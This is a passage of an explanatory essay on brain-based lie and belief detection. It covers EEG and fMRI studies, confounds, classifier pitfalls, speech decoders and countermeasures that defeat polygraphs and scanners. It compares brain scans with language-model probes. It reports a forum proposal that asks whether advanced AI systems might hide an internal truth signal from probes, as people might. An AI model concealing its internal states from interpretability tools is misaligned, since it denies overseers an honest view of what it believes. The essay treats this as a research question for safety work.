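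A 2026 study in the journal *NeuroImage*, led by Emely Voltz at the same university, applied this approach to lies about personal information. The researchers told each of 32 people to lie about one category, such as their origin or address, and to answer truthfully about the rest (Setionago, 2026, *Brain signals can reveal when a person is preparing to tell a lie*). Two and a half seconds before each question, participants saw a cue word naming its category. For example, a person told to lie about their origin might see the word "origin" and then "Birth country = Germany?" A quarter of the questions required a lie.

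Again, people showed stronger signs of attention and preparation after the cue to lie, before the question appeared. Using the three most informative measurements, the researchers tried to identify the category each person was lying about. They were right for 24 of the 32 people (75%), wrong for one, and had inconclusive results for the other seven. Excluding the inconclusive results, they were right for 96% of people.

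The share of lies suggests there were four equally common categories, in which case guessing would have been right for about eight people. The result is therefore well above chance, but the task was easier than detecting an unknown lie because everyone had a category to lie about. The assigned category was also the only one with a special instruction, so its cue word may have attracted attention for that reason. A person told to do something else unusual when they saw the word "origin", such as press a different button, might have shown similar signs of preparation.

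Instructed lies remain common in EEG research. In *Psychobiological Correlates of Instructed Deceptive Responding*, 48 people answered ten harmless questions about themselves, truthfully in one session and falsely in another. The questions were the same in both sessions, so their content didn't differ, but the volunteers still lied only because the researchers told them to.

*An EEG Dataset of Neural Signatures in a Competitive Two-Player Game* contains recordings from 12 pairs of people who played a card game designed to encourage them to deceive each other, with the players switching roles. The players had a reason to lie and a real person to deceive, and researchers can use the rules of the game to label what happened. Such recordings could help show whether a classifier trained on instructed lies also works when people have their own reasons to deceive.

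Near-infrared spectroscopy measures blood oxygen by shining light through the skull. It is cheaper and more portable than fMRI, so it could in principle be used in an ordinary interview room. But its signal is noisier, and the light reaches only the outer parts of the brain. It would miss deeper areas such as the anterior cingulate cortex, one of the first regions that researchers linked to lying.

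## Do brain scans detect lying itself or something that accompanies it?

Lying usually comes with other mental activity. A liar often has to recall the truth and hold it back, stands to gain something, and may fear being caught. Each of these can also happen without a lie. A witness recalls the crime, a customer openly asks for a discount out of self-interest, and a truthful suspect may be terrified. Brain scans may detect one of these rather than the lie itself, much as the text classifier trained on the Miami statements seems to have detected feelings.

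High accuracy in one experiment cannot show whether a classifier detects lying or something that accompanies it, just as it could not reveal that a language-model probe was partly tracking the length of statements. If every lie in an experiment earns the volunteer money and every truthful answer costs money, a classifier that detects the prospect of money will do as well as one that detects lying. Testing the classifiers on new people does not help, because lying pays those people too. To tell the two classifiers apart, researchers need profitable choices that involve no lie.

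### Remembering without lying

In the early card experiments, volunteers lied about a card they had also memorised and hidden in a pocket. Gamer, Klimecki and colleagues (2012), in *fMRI-activation patterns in the detection of concealed information rely on memory-related effects*, tested whether memory alone could produce the brain activity that others had attributed to deception. Their 23 volunteers each chose one of three envelopes, all of which contained a jack of spades and a 20-euro note, and hid the contents in a pocket. Shortly before the scan, they also memorised a king of spades and a 100-euro note that the experimenter showed them.

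In the scanner, the volunteers saw these four items and eight unfamiliar ones, 20 times each, and pressed the same button every time. Nobody asked them whether they recognised anything, so they had no opportunity to lie. The hidden items still produced more activity than the unfamiliar ones in several areas, including the lower frontal lobes on both sides. Many earlier studies had linked similar frontal regions to deception.

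The researchers then compared these scans with those from a very similar experiment in 2007, in which volunteers had to conceal what they knew. By their usual statistical standard, no part of the brain differed between the two experiments in its extra activity for hidden items. Under a looser standard, one small region on the right showed a larger increase in 2007.

Rarity may explain some of the activity, since the familiar items appeared only a third of the time. But the hidden items also produced a stronger response than the items the experimenter had shown briefly, which were just as rare. Gamer and colleagues think the volunteers had processed the hidden items more deeply and so remembered them better. Lying may still add to the response, but an experiment that compares lies about memorable items with truths about forgettable ones cannot isolate its effect.

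Tests for hidden knowledge are meant to detect memory, but innocent people who know the details of a crime remain a problem with fMRI. In *Memory detection using fMRI* (2015), one group carried out a realistic staged crime, another only planned it, and an innocent group learned half of the details in a neutral setting. Known details produced similar average brain activity in all three groups, so an innocent person who knew them would have a high risk of failing. Patterns of activity across many voxels did differ somewhat between those who carried out the crime and the informed innocent group.

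### Lies that people choose to tell

In most brain-scanning studies, volunteers lie because an experimenter tells them to. They face no temptation, do nothing wrong, and don't decide for themselves whether to lie. According to *Telling Lies*, few researchers have studied that decision, perhaps because it is much easier to instruct people than to let them choose.

Greene and Paxton (2009), in *Patterns of neural activity associated with honest and dishonest moral decisions*, gave 35 people a chance to lie for money without telling them to. The volunteers predicted coin tosses, winning money when right and losing it when wrong. In some rounds they recorded their prediction in advance, and in others they kept it private and reported afterwards whether it had been right. As a cover story, the researchers said they were studying whether people could foresee the future. Fourteen volunteers claimed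 to be right 84% of the time on average, which is very unlikely without cheating. Another 14, whom the researchers classified as honest, claimed 52%.

As the extra-effort hypothesis predicts, some frontal control regions were more active when the dishonest group claimed wins in the private rounds. But the increase was stronger and more widespread when they admitted losses. Those admissions took 0.80 seconds on average, compared with 0.61 seconds for losses they had no chance to hide. The honest group showed no extra activity or delay when admitting losses. A detector of mental effort might therefore flag a dishonest person who was telling the truth.

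The comparison may understate the activity during lies, because the researchers could not tell which claimed wins were false. Someone who claims to have predicted a fair coin correctly 84% of the time is probably lying about roughly 40% of those claimed wins. The honest wins would have diluted any signal from the lies.

*Cognitive control increases honesty in cheaters* (Speer, Smidts and Boksem, 2020) used a task that let the researchers track cheating on each attempt. They paid 40 volunteers for reporting that they had found three differences between two pictures, but half of the pairs contained only one or two. On average, volunteers claimed to have found three in 26% of these pairs. Some of the false claims may have been honest miscounts, although the researchers had tested the pictures on other people to make that unlikely.

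Frequent cheaters had more activity in two control regions when they were honest than when they cheated. In people who rarely cheated, greater activity in one of these regions, the left inferior frontal gyrus, was associated with cheating. People seem to need control to depart from their usual behaviour, whether that is honesty or cheating. This could explain why some earlier studies found that honesty requires control and others found that dishonesty does, a difference Abe (2020) points out in *Overriding a moral default for honesty or dishonesty*. It also means that the same rise in activity could suggest a lie in one person and honesty in another.

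An EEG study described in Neuroscience News' *To Cheat or Not to Cheat?* supports this account. The researchers first measured brain activity during the Stroop task, in which people typically name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The task involves no lying, but the signal of mental control recorded during it helped the researchers estimate who was being honest or dishonest in a separate cheating task.

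Pattern classifiers can detect differences that don't show up in average brain activity. In *Different Neural Mechanisms Underlie Non-habitual Honesty and Non-habitual Cheating*, Speer, Smidts and Boksem (2021) re-examined the left inferior frontal gyrus, where average activity was the same for cheaters being honest and honest people cheating. A classifier distinguished the two with 78% accuracy, using data combined from many choices by each person. But it may have detected a difference in motive, as the researchers suggest that cheaters have to suppress their desire for money to be honest, while honest people have to suppress their desire to think well of themselves to cheat.

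Fear of exposure may also contribute to the brain activity seen during lying. In *Reputation risk during dishonest social decision-making*, people chose whether to lie, sometimes with their reputation at risk. Most of the regions linked to lying looked more active when people lied with their reputation at risk, but the difference was statistically reliable only in part of the left insula. The right caudate, a region deeper in the brain, was more active during lies whether or not reputation was at risk.

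Letting participants choose whether to lie also creates a confound. According to *When is Deceptive Message Production More Effortful than Truth-Telling?*, skilled liars may be the ones who choose to lie, so a difference between lies and truths could partly be a difference between the people telling them.

### Two games with the same payoffs

Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, separated lying from self-interest by having the same people play two games. In both, a volunteer in the scanner sees two ways of dividing money with another person. For example, option A might give the volunteer $10 and the other person $7, and option B might do the reverse. The other person chooses without seeing the amounts, so they depend on a message from the volunteer.

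In the deception game, the volunteer tells the other person that either option A or option B will earn them more money. Recommending A is a lie. In the control game, the volunteer says only "I prefer that you choose option A", or the same about B. Recommending A is just as selfish here, but it is not a lie. The researchers told volunteers that recipients follow the message 78% of the time, so volunteers had little reason to tell the truth in the hope that it wouldn't be believed.

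Forty people took part, but the researchers excluded seven who made the same type of choice more than 90% of the time in at least one game. The remaining 33 made 40 choices in each game. They recommended the selfish option 61.9% of the time in the control game and 54.6% of the time when doing so required a lie, so some were evidently reluctant to lie.

The researchers trained a pattern classifier on scans from the deception game and always tested it on a person whose scans were left out of the training. When they averaged the scans of each person's lies into one image and the scans of their truthful messages into another, the classifier distinguished the two images 78.8% of the time. On single messages, its AUC was only 56.6%.

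They then applied the same classifier to the control game, where nobody was lying. It distinguished selfish choices from generous ones about as well as it had distinguished lies from truths. A classifier that detected lying itself should have done no better than chance.

| Measurement | Lies and truths, deception game | Selfish and generous choices, control game |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on averaged images | 78.8% | 69.7% |
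| AUC on single choices | 56.6% | 55.4% |

The differences between the two games are small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers mixed lies from the first game with selfish choices from the second, the classifier could not tell the two apart. Without the second game, the 78.8% result from the first would have looked like successful lie detection.

Lee and colleagues list several features the games share that the classifier may have detected. These include self-interest, working out what the other person will believe, and the arousal that comes with breaking a social norm. The experiment does not show which mattered most.

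### Removing the shared signal

The researchers next tried to remove whatever the games had in common. Their classifier works like a language-model probe, with a list of weights, *b*, one for each voxel. From the control game, they calculated a second list, *C*₂, of the covariances between each voxel's activity and the volunteers' choices. A positive covariance means the voxel tends to be more active during selfish choices.

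If *b* points partly in the same direction as *C*₂, selfish choices will raise the classifier's score even when nobody is lying. The correction subtracts that part of *b*:

*b*′ = *b* − (*b*·*C*₂ ÷ *C*₂·*C*₂) *C*₂.

Suppose there are only two voxels, with *b* = (2, 1) and *C*₂ = (1, 1). Then *b*·*C*₂ is 3 and *C*₂·*C*₂ is 2, so the correction subtracts 1.5 × (1, 1) and leaves *b*′ = (0.5, −0.5). An equal rise in both voxels now cancels out. The activity levels in this table are invented to show the effect.

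| Message | Activity in the two voxels | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous and truthful | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Selfish, but not a lie | (1, 1) | 3 | 0 |
| Lie | (1.5, 0.5) | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The original classifier gives the selfish message almost the same score as the lie, while the corrected one gives a higher score only to the lie. If both voxels are equally noisy, the correction makes the lie stand out less than half as clearly from the truthful message but about three times as clearly from the selfish one.

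With real scans, the researchers also adjusted how much of *C*₂ to subtract so that the classifier would do no better than guessing in the control game. They compared this method with three others. One discarded the voxels that responded to selfish choices, but those voxels often helped to identify lies, so accuracy on lies fell as well. Another labelled every choice in the control game as truthful during training. This also reduced accuracy, and the classifier still tended to score selfish choices higher than generous ones.

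### How much was left

After the correction, the classifier's scores no longer tracked selfish choices in the control game. Its AUC on single messages in the deception game barely changed, falling from 56.6% to 56.0%. Its AUC was 53.3% on the harder task of distinguishing lies from merely selfish choices.

A lie detector that has to pick out liars among truthful people with something to gain should be judged on that group. Lee and colleagues compare this harder task to using a pregnancy test on people with certain cancers. The test detects a hormone that these cancers can also produce, so it works well in the general population but badly in a group that includes such patients.

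The 53.3% is some evidence of a signal that selfishness does not explain, since chance alone would produce a result that good less than 2% of the time. After the correction, parts of the frontal lobes, including the superior frontal gyrus, still helped to identify lies, but an area at the back of the brain that processes vision no longer did. *The path of dishonesty* (2023), an EEG study of 150 people, also found an additional mental process, late in the response, that occurred only when people were dishonest.

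However, the correction can remove only signals that the control game also produces. Only the deception game requires volunteers to think about whether a message is true, and Lee and colleagues suggest that this may produce some of the remaining signal. Guilt about lying could also contribute, in which case the detector might miss a liar who felt none. Neither game included an interrogation, so the experiment provides little evidence about the fear of being caught. Researchers would need further control tasks to rule out these explanations.

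The remaining signal, whatever it reflects, is far too weak for a practical lie detector. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 53.3% means correctly classifying about 52% of an even mix of lies and selfish choices. The AUC of 56.0% for lies and truths means about 54% accuracy, the same as the average for people judging without any aid.

Averaging repeated answers would reduce the noise, but by the same calculation, it would take about 480 repetitions of each answer to distinguish lies from selfish choices with 90% accuracy. That assumes the signal stays the same throughout, which is doubtful because a lie gets easier with practice. Volunteers in this experiment also chose between two prepared messages, whereas people outside the laboratory can decide what to say and how to mislead.

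## Can the method used on language models be applied to a human brain?

The mathematics of a language-model probe works just as well on a brain scan, with the activity in each voxel replacing the model's activations. *Evidence of memory from brain data* (Murphy and Rissman, 2020) describes an experiment in which volunteers studied 200 faces and, about an hour later, saw them in a scanner among 200 new ones. A classifier was 83% accurate at distinguishing the faces people correctly recognised from those they correctly judged to be new.

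A classifier can therefore read some mental states from a brain scan. But its accuracy depends on its data, and a scanner provides much worse data than a language model does.

### Activations and voxels

| | Language model | Person in an fMRI scanner |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers record | The exact numbers the model computes | Blood oxygen, which changes after brain activity |
| Timing | A separate recording for each token | One image every second or two, of a signal that lags by several seconds |
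| Smallest unit | A single activation | A voxel containing up to a million neurons |
| Repeating a question | Same activations, no memory of the last time | Different response, and the person remembers |
| Other subjects | Any number of identical copies | Every brain is different |

According to *Reading Minds* (Mertz, 2017), a change in blood oxygen may come six seconds after the event that caused it. In that time a suspect can hear a question, remember the truth, decide to lie and answer, so a brain scan that measures blood oxygen mixes the signals from all these steps. A probe on a language model can read the activations at a single word, such as "yes" or "no". EEG avoids the delay but locates brain activity only roughly.

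A scan also can't distinguish between the neurons within a voxel. Suppose half of them become more active during a lie and the other half become less active by the same amount. The total stays the same, so the scan shows no change, even though recording the neurons separately would reveal a clear signal. Training a probe on a language model would also be much harder if researchers could see only the sums of thousands of activations.

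*SynBrain* (2025), which describes a program for predicting brain responses to pictures, reports that individual voxels respond quite differently when a person sees the same picture again. Whole regions, such as one that responds to faces, are more consistent.

Researchers can reduce this noise by collecting more examples, but scanning is slow. In one experiment on belief, described below, volunteers took about 26 minutes to judge 120 statements. At that rate, one person would need almost 600 hours in the scanner to judge as many examples as the probes in *Telling FIBS* were trained on.

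Researchers can train a probe on one copy of a language model and use it on every other copy, but a person has no copies. John-Dylan Haynes, a neuroscientist whom Mertz interviewed, says that brains represent information differently enough that it is best to train a classifier on the person whose thoughts it will read. To train a lie detector on a particular suspect, investigators would need a supply of that suspect's known lies. Brains do have some similarities, though. *From Activation to Specificity* (2026) compared two people who looked at pictures and found that the main regions representing concepts such as "animal" were in corresponding places.

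### More voxels than examples

Jin, Strasburger and colleagues (2009) illustrate the problem of training a classifier on too few examples in *Feature selection for fMRI-based deception detection*. They used scans of 61 people who had taken Kozel's ring-or-watch test. Each person contributed one map of brain activity during lies and one during truthful answers, for 122 examples in total. Each map contained 65,166 voxels, about 534 times the number of examples.

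With so many voxels, a linear classifier can separate its training examples perfectly even if the labels are random. Some voxels will also look informative by chance. Even if none of the 65,166 had anything to do with lying, about 65 would show a difference between lies and truths large enough to occur by chance only once in a thousand tries.

Without further selection of voxels, a support vector machine, a widely used type of classifier, was right 55.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two other types scored below 60%. The researchers also merged the voxels into large cubes, as Davatzikos and colleagues had done when they reported 88% accuracy, but accuracy was still below 60%. They suggested that the two studies differed in their volunteers and classifier settings.

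Jin and colleagues then looked for the most useful voxels. They divided the maps into ten parts and ran four selection methods on nine parts at a time, choosing 50 voxels in each run. They kept the 124 voxels that appeared on at least four of the 40 resulting lists. A classifier that used only these voxels was significantly more accurate.

But the researchers tested this classifier on the same maps they had used to choose the voxels. Each map had influenced 36 of the 40 lists. Even if the maps had contained only random noise, with every voxel varying independently, choosing the 124 voxels that best separated the lies from the truths and then testing on the same maps would give an accuracy close to 100%. Such a classifier would do no better than chance on new people. Neighbouring voxels in a real scan tend to vary together, so this method inflates the accuracy less, but the test cannot show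 how much of the improvement was real.

The selection methods also gave different results. One consistently picked 51 voxels and another 43, but only six voxels were on both lists. The final 124 voxels did form clusters, some in regions that earlier studies had linked to lying. To find out whether these voxels help detect lies, researchers would have to test them on people whose scans played no part in choosing them.

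A classifier can work with few training examples if the signal is strong and the measurements are exact. Philosophybear's probes had about 30 activations for every training example, yet they worked on new speakers. fMRI, however, gives few examples and noisy measurements.

### A proposal to search for truth in the brain

Burns and colleagues developed contrast-consistent search for language models. Without using labeled examples, the method looks for a pattern in a model's activations that represents a statement and its negation as opposites. A post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, proposed trying the method on people with ultra-high-field fMRI, which uses a stronger magnet than most scanners to capture finer detail.

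The author argued that researchers cannot say whether a language model is lying without knowing what it would mean for the model to believe something, and that the concept of belief comes from people. With people, researchers can ask a trustworthy volunteer what they believe and compare the answer with the scan. The author also thought researchers should make sure that methods for interpreting AI also work on humans before relying on those methods to make powerful AI systems safe.

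In such an experiment, a volunteer might read "Cats are mammals" and, at another time, "Cats are not mammals". A computer would search the scans for the same kind of pattern without using the volunteer's answers, so researchers could later use those answers to check whether the pattern matched what the volunteer believed.

The author predicted that the brain has a simple pattern for truth if people evaluate statements the way the method assumes. If the brain has no such pattern, researchers might have to reconsider whether to expect one in future AI systems. The author also wanted to know whether the pattern would persist while a person was lying, and whether people could hide it by thinking about something else. If they could, advanced AI systems might be able to do something similar.

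The author promised a second post describing the experiment in detail, but neither that post nor any results seem to have appeared. The closest existing data may be from Tuckute (2025), which used ultra-high-field scans of eight people listening to 200 sentences to study how the brain organises language. The study did not look for signs of truth.

The method would again be short of examples. At the pace of the belief experiment, a volunteer could judge about 140 pairs of statements in an hour, while each scan would contain tens of thousands of voxels. Language models also have more activations than researchers usually have pairs, but truth was sometimes prominent enough in those activations for the method to find it.

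The method tends to find the most prominent feature in the data, which in a brain scan may not be truth. "Cats are not mammals" is more surprising than "Cats are mammals", and a volunteer may also be preparing to press a different button for each. Surprise and the planned answer could therefore both differ between a statement and its negation in the way the method requires. Volunteers would also remember the first version when they read the second, whereas a language model processes each one separately. Even for AI, Farquhar and colleagues were over 95% confident that the method would not directly help with alignment.

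The author's main reservation was that the method reaches beliefs only through language, and people can know things they cannot put into words. For example, after surgery that cuts the main connection between the two halves of the brain, patients often cannot describe something that only the half without language knows, but they can still act on it. The author thought this weakness of contrast-consistent search applies to AI as much as to people.

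More recent work gives some support to this reservation. Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?*, argue that to understand a sentence, people must go beyond its surface meaning and build a detailed mental model of the situation it describes. A search limited to the brain's language areas might miss that model. However, *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) reports similarities between language models and brain regions that represent a concept whether it appears in words or in pictures. Scans of those regions might reveal some of what a person knows in forms other than language, although representing a concept is much simpler than believing a statement about it.

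### Reading belief instead of deceit

Suppose a suspect says, "I have never been to the warehouse." A deceit detector would look for signs of lying, such as extra mental effort, and might give a wrong result because of fear or self-interest. A belief detector would instead check whether the suspect's brain treats "I have been to the warehouse" as true, then compare the result with the statement. A frightened but truthful suspect should pass, as long as fear does not change the signal for belief.

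Such a detector would also be easier to train, because researchers could ask volunteers to judge statements honestly and would not need them to lie. Researchers would then not have to worry about whether lies told on an experimenter's instructions resemble real ones.

Harris and colleagues looked for a signal of this kind in *Functional neuroimaging of belief, disbelief, and uncertainty* (2008). They scanned 14 adults while they judged written statements to be true, false or undecidable. The statements ranged from arithmetic and geography to religion and the volunteers' own lives. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, was more active when people judged a statement true than when they judged one false.

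A follow-up study, *The Neural Correlates of Religious and Nonreligious Belief*, found the same difference for statements about God and for ordinary facts. But this region is also important for emotion, reward and thinking about oneself, so activity there does not by itself reveal a belief.

Bruns, Scholz and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Correlates of Self-Referential Belief Processes*, point out that Harris and colleagues did not measure participants' certainty in their 2008 study, so they may not have separated belief from certainty. In their own experiment, Bruns, Scholz and colleagues asked 27 people to judge whether words such as "lazy" described themselves, someone close to them or Angela Merkel, and then to rate how certain they were. Belief was again associated with more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, and uncertainty with activity in another region, higher up in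 the frontal lobes.

The two regions may let researchers separate belief from certainty, but these results are group averages. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, the belief signal appeared only when people gave their judgment, not while they read the statement, so its timing is also unclear.

The kind of belief may matter too. Howlett and Paulus (2015), in *The Neural Basis of Testable and Non-Testable Beliefs*, found that brain activity differed between claims people could test and claims they could not. A classifier trained on facts about geography might therefore do badly on religious beliefs.

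### Belief or the planned answer?

In *Single trial decoding of belief decision making from EEG and fMRI data*, Douglas, Lau and colleagues (2013) tried to read belief from single judgments. Fourteen people each judged about 180 statements while being scanned, on the same range of subjects as in the experiment by Harris and colleagues. The researchers tried four types of classifier, training each one separately for each person. On average, the classifiers predicted whether the person would accept or reject a statement with 80% to 91% accuracy.

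This is far better than the AUC of under 57% for single lies in Lee and colleagues' deception game, but the way the data were selected and split may have helped. People answered so quickly that several judgments could fall within one brain image, so the researchers kept only runs of two or more identical answers. They then split these judgments randomly between training and testing. Scans taken close together tend to be similar, so the classifier may sometimes have succeeded by matching a test scan to a training scan from the same run.

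A bigger problem is that the labels don't separate what people believed from what they answered. The researchers' only record of a person's belief was the key that person pressed. Everyone was supposed to answer honestly, so belief and answer always matched. A classifier that read only the planned answer would have done just as well as one that read belief, but it couldn't detect a lie, as this table shows.

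| What the person believes | Answer given | Output if the classifier reads belief | Output if the classifier reads the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement is true | "True" (honest) | True | True |
| Statement is false | "False" (honest) | False | False |
| Statement is true | "False" (lie) | True | False |
| Statement is false | "True" (lie) | False | True |

Researchers could distinguish the two classifiers by training on honest answers and testing on lies. Bruns and colleagues took a smaller precaution by randomly changing which button meant "yes". This kept people from preparing a particular finger movement while reading, but they could still prepare their answer.

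### What a belief detector would miss

A detector can detect a person's judgment of a statement only if the person makes one. In *Integration of word meaning and world knowledge in language comprehension*, people read sentences that were false or made no sense. HealthDay's *Truth, Lies, and Language Processing* gives the examples "Dutch trains are white", which is false, and "Dutch trains are sour", which makes no sense. Their brains responded to both kinds equally quickly, so people seem to check sentences against what they know as they read. But Bruns and colleagues cite research suggesting that people evaluate truth only when the task or their frame of mind calls for it. If so, a suspect who read a statement without judging whether it was true might produce no useful signal.

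People also think about many statements they don't believe. On one view described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a mental representation counts as a belief only if it plays the right role in a person's thinking. An innocent suspect who has heard the prosecution's story many times can picture the stolen money in the car without believing it was ever there. A detector would have to distinguish that mental picture from a belief, much as a probe on a language model has to distinguish what the model represents as true from what it represents a character as believing.

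Like any lie detector, a belief detector would miss true statements meant to mislead and false memories. It also could not detect a lie about a subject if investigators had not thought to test the suspect's beliefs about it.

### Turning brain activity into words

Some researchers use language models to reconstruct what a person is hearing or imagining. Scientific American's *A Brain Scanner Combined with an AI Language Model* describes the best-known example, a decoder that Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas published in 2023. Three people each spent 16 hours in an fMRI scanner, over 15 sessions, listening to podcasts and radio stories. A program learned from the scans to predict how each person's brain would respond to particular words.

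The decoder works by guessing and checking. GPT-1, an early language model, generates several ways a story might continue. The decoder predicts the brain response to each one, compares the predictions with the real scan and keeps the closest matches. It then repeats the process for the next few words. The guesses help because a single fMRI image can reflect up to about 20 words, too many to separate from the scan alone.

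At 72% to 82% of the time points in the stories, the decoded text was closer in meaning to the original than chance would predict. These figures measure similarity in meaning, not the share of words that were right. In one story, the narrator pressed their face to a bedroom window, expecting to see eyes looking back, and found only darkness. In the decoded version, the narrator walked up to the window, opened it, looked out and saw nothing. The decoder captured the gist but added that the narrator opened the window, a detail that might matter a great deal in court.

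The decoder also had trouble with pronouns and could not recover names of people or places, so it might not reveal who did what. When people imagined telling a one-minute story or watched a silent film, it was less accurate but still better than chance. Huth thought it was decoding "something that is deeper than language".

A decoder of this kind does not detect lies. If a suspect silently rehearsed a false alibi, a perfect decoder would print the alibi. It could expose the lie only if the suspect also thought about what really happened, and investigators would then need a way to tell which account was remembered and which was made up. Murphy and Rissman noted in 2020 that no brain-based test could reconstruct the contents of a person's memory without cues from the examiner.

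Language models also make decoded text look more reliable than it is, because they produce fluent sentences even when the brain recording contains little information. *Brain-CLIPLM* (2026) uses EEG to identify keywords and a language model to build a sentence around them. It reports that the recordings added information about particular sentences beyond what the language model could guess, but argues that EEG is better suited to recovering a compressed version of the meaning than a complete sentence. In a lie detector, the language model could add a word that changes the meaning of a statement, such as "not".

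### Training on other people

If a decoder needs many hours of recordings from each person, a suspect can prevent its use by refusing to take part. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) used 13.5 hours of scans from each of eight people and found that adding hours per person helped more than adding people. It also found that current decoders capture grammar better than meaning, which is a drawback for reading beliefs.

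Researchers have since reduced the amount of training each new person needs. In *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, Tang and Huth (2024) first trained decoders on ten hours of brain recordings from each of two "reference" people. A third person then listened to some of the same stories or watched the same silent films as the reference people. Using all three people's brain responses to this shared material, the researchers trained a program to convert the third person's brain activity into the corresponding activity in the reference brains, so that they could apply the existing decoders to it.

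| Training data from the new person | Decoding score, in standard deviations above chance |
|---|---|
| 70 minutes of stories, using other people's decoders | 9.2 |
| 70 minutes of silent films, using other people's decoders | 8.3 |
| 10 hours of stories, using the person's own decoder | 15.3 |

With about an hour of scanning, the borrowed decoders scored more than half as high as one trained on the person for ten hours. They also outperformed decoders trained on the same small amount of the person's own data. The experiment involved only three people, all of whom cooperated.

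For pictures, *ZEBRA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses fMRI to reconstruct what a new person is looking at without first adapting to that person's brain. In separate work, Wang (2025) reports a single system for decoding speech from the combined brain recordings of 159 people in four languages.

d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, used EEG and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Their data came from 723 people who read or heard a total of five million words. The decoder improved steadily with more data and could recognise words that were not in its training examples. It worked better with MEG than with EEG, and better when people read than when they listened. But decoding language without implants remains difficult, as *Decoding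 Mandarin Action Verbs from EEG Using a Dual-LSTM Network* acknowledged in 2026.

Researchers disagree about how far this trend will go. Martin Schrimpf, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the Texas research, told Scientific American that he expects decoders to need less individual training as researchers find more similarities between brains. Huth expects the opposite, because a more accurate decoder will need to capture more of the detail that makes each brain different.

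### Why decoders still need cooperation

The Texas decoder needs cooperation during both training and use. To train it, a person must lie still and pay attention for hours. Even then, they can defeat it by silently telling themselves a different story. When participants did this in the study, the decoder produced gibberish.

Training a decoder on other people weakens the first of these protections. Tang and Huth point out that the new person must still cooperate while researchers match their brain to the others. But someone who agrees to watch silent films in a scanner may not realise that the recordings could help decode language. If a system like *ZEBRA* worked for language, a suspect would not need a training session and could resist only during the test.

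A belief detector might be harder to resist than a language decoder if people automatically judge whether familiar statements are true. Nobody seems to have tested this. The volunteers in the belief experiments had no reason to hide their judgments, and they could have spoiled the scans by moving their heads.

### Electrodes in the brain

Surgeons sometimes place electrodes directly on the surface of the brain, for example to find the source of a patient's epileptic seizures. Each electrode picks up the combined activity of roughly half a million neurons without the delay of fMRI. Kai Miller, a researcher Mertz interviewed, recorded from patients this way while showing them pictures of faces and houses. He used the recordings to identify which they were seeing with 95% accuracy and to determine when they saw it to within about 20 milliseconds.

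Recordings from inside the skull also carry less noise, which has helped researchers decode language. *Brain-to-text* describes a system that decoded phrases people spoke aloud. In *Imagined speech can be decoded from low- and cross-frequency intracranial EEG features*, Proix, Delgado Saa and colleagues (2022) extended the approach to speech that people only imagined.

Implanted electrodes would solve the timing problem for a lie detector, but an inner-speech decoder would still output a false alibi that a person silently rehearsed. The electrodes also cover only the parts of the brain where surgeons place them for medical reasons, so researchers studying belief could not choose which regions to record.

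## How might people learn to defeat a lie detector?

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from volunteers who had not trained to beat the test. Someone with more to lose might use a countermeasure during the test, such as a hidden movement or a distracting thought. They might also change what they know or believe beforehand. Anyone who can practise on the detector may learn which methods work.

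### Altering one side of a comparison

The comparison question test and the concealed information test both compare two sets of reactions from the same person. The result depends only on the difference between the two sets, so a person can change it by altering either one. This table uses invented numbers for a guilty person, who fails if the relevant questions produce the stronger reaction.

| What changes | Relevant questions | Comparison questions | Result |
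|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 5 | Fails |
| Both reactions are weaker | 6 | 3 | Fails |
| The comparison reaction is stronger | 8 | 10 | Passes |
| The relevant reaction is weaker | 4 | 5 | Passes |

People without training tend to try what the second row describes. *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures on the Physiological Detection of Deception* (Honts, Raskin and colleagues, 1988) covers four staged-crime experiments with 65 people. Of the guilty volunteers, 60% said they had tried to defeat the test, most often by relaxing or controlling their breathing. Staying calm throughout may lower both reactions and leave the difference between them unchanged.

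Training makes people much better at defeating a polygraph. *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of Polygraph Tests* (Honts et al., 1994) reports an experiment with 120 people in which researchers taught 80 of the 100 guilty volunteers to perform either a small physical action or a mental task during the comparison questions. About half of those trained beat the test, and the two methods worked equally well. The researchers had difficulty detecting the countermeasures, both by observation and with instruments.

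In the earlier screening example, the test caught 9 of the 10 liars. If all 10 had this training and half of them passed, the test would catch only 5 and would still flag 999 truthful people.

Tests for hidden knowledge have the same weakness. *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of the Concealed Knowledge Test* (1996) reports a staged-crime experiment with 40 people in which a physical countermeasure and, to a lesser extent, a mental one reduced accuracy. According to Ben-Shakhar, two studies found that mental countermeasures made sweating measurements less accurate but did not affect breathing measurements. An examiner who records both may therefore have some protection against mental countermeasures.

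The National Research Council noted that most of the evidence that countermeasures work came from one group of researchers, and all of it came from staged crimes. The training was very short, and the Council found no published research on people with extensive training and a strong motive, such as spies, so the effect in real cases could be larger or smaller. Nobody had reported testing whether people could learn to weaken their reactions to the relevant questions, though many experts assumed that they couldn't.

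Motion sensors can reveal some of the muscle movements people use as countermeasures. Examiners often say they can spot countermeasures, but the Council found no evidence that they can detect mental ones. It suggested looking for a distinctive pattern of bodily responses that would reveal each countermeasure. Researchers had apparently not tried this.

Innocent people use countermeasures too, because they are afraid of failing. But some countermeasures make a truthful person look more deceptive. Several agencies told the Council that they may treat an employee who appears to be using countermeasures the same as one who fails.

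### Countermeasures in a brain scanner

People can change a brain scan by controlling what they pay attention to, even though they cannot directly control the blood flow in their brain. In *Lying in the scanner* (2011), Ganis and colleagues used fMRI to detect whether people were concealing their date of birth, which appeared among other dates. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33% when the volunteers made tiny hidden movements in response to some of the other dates, apparently because the movements made those dates meaningful too.

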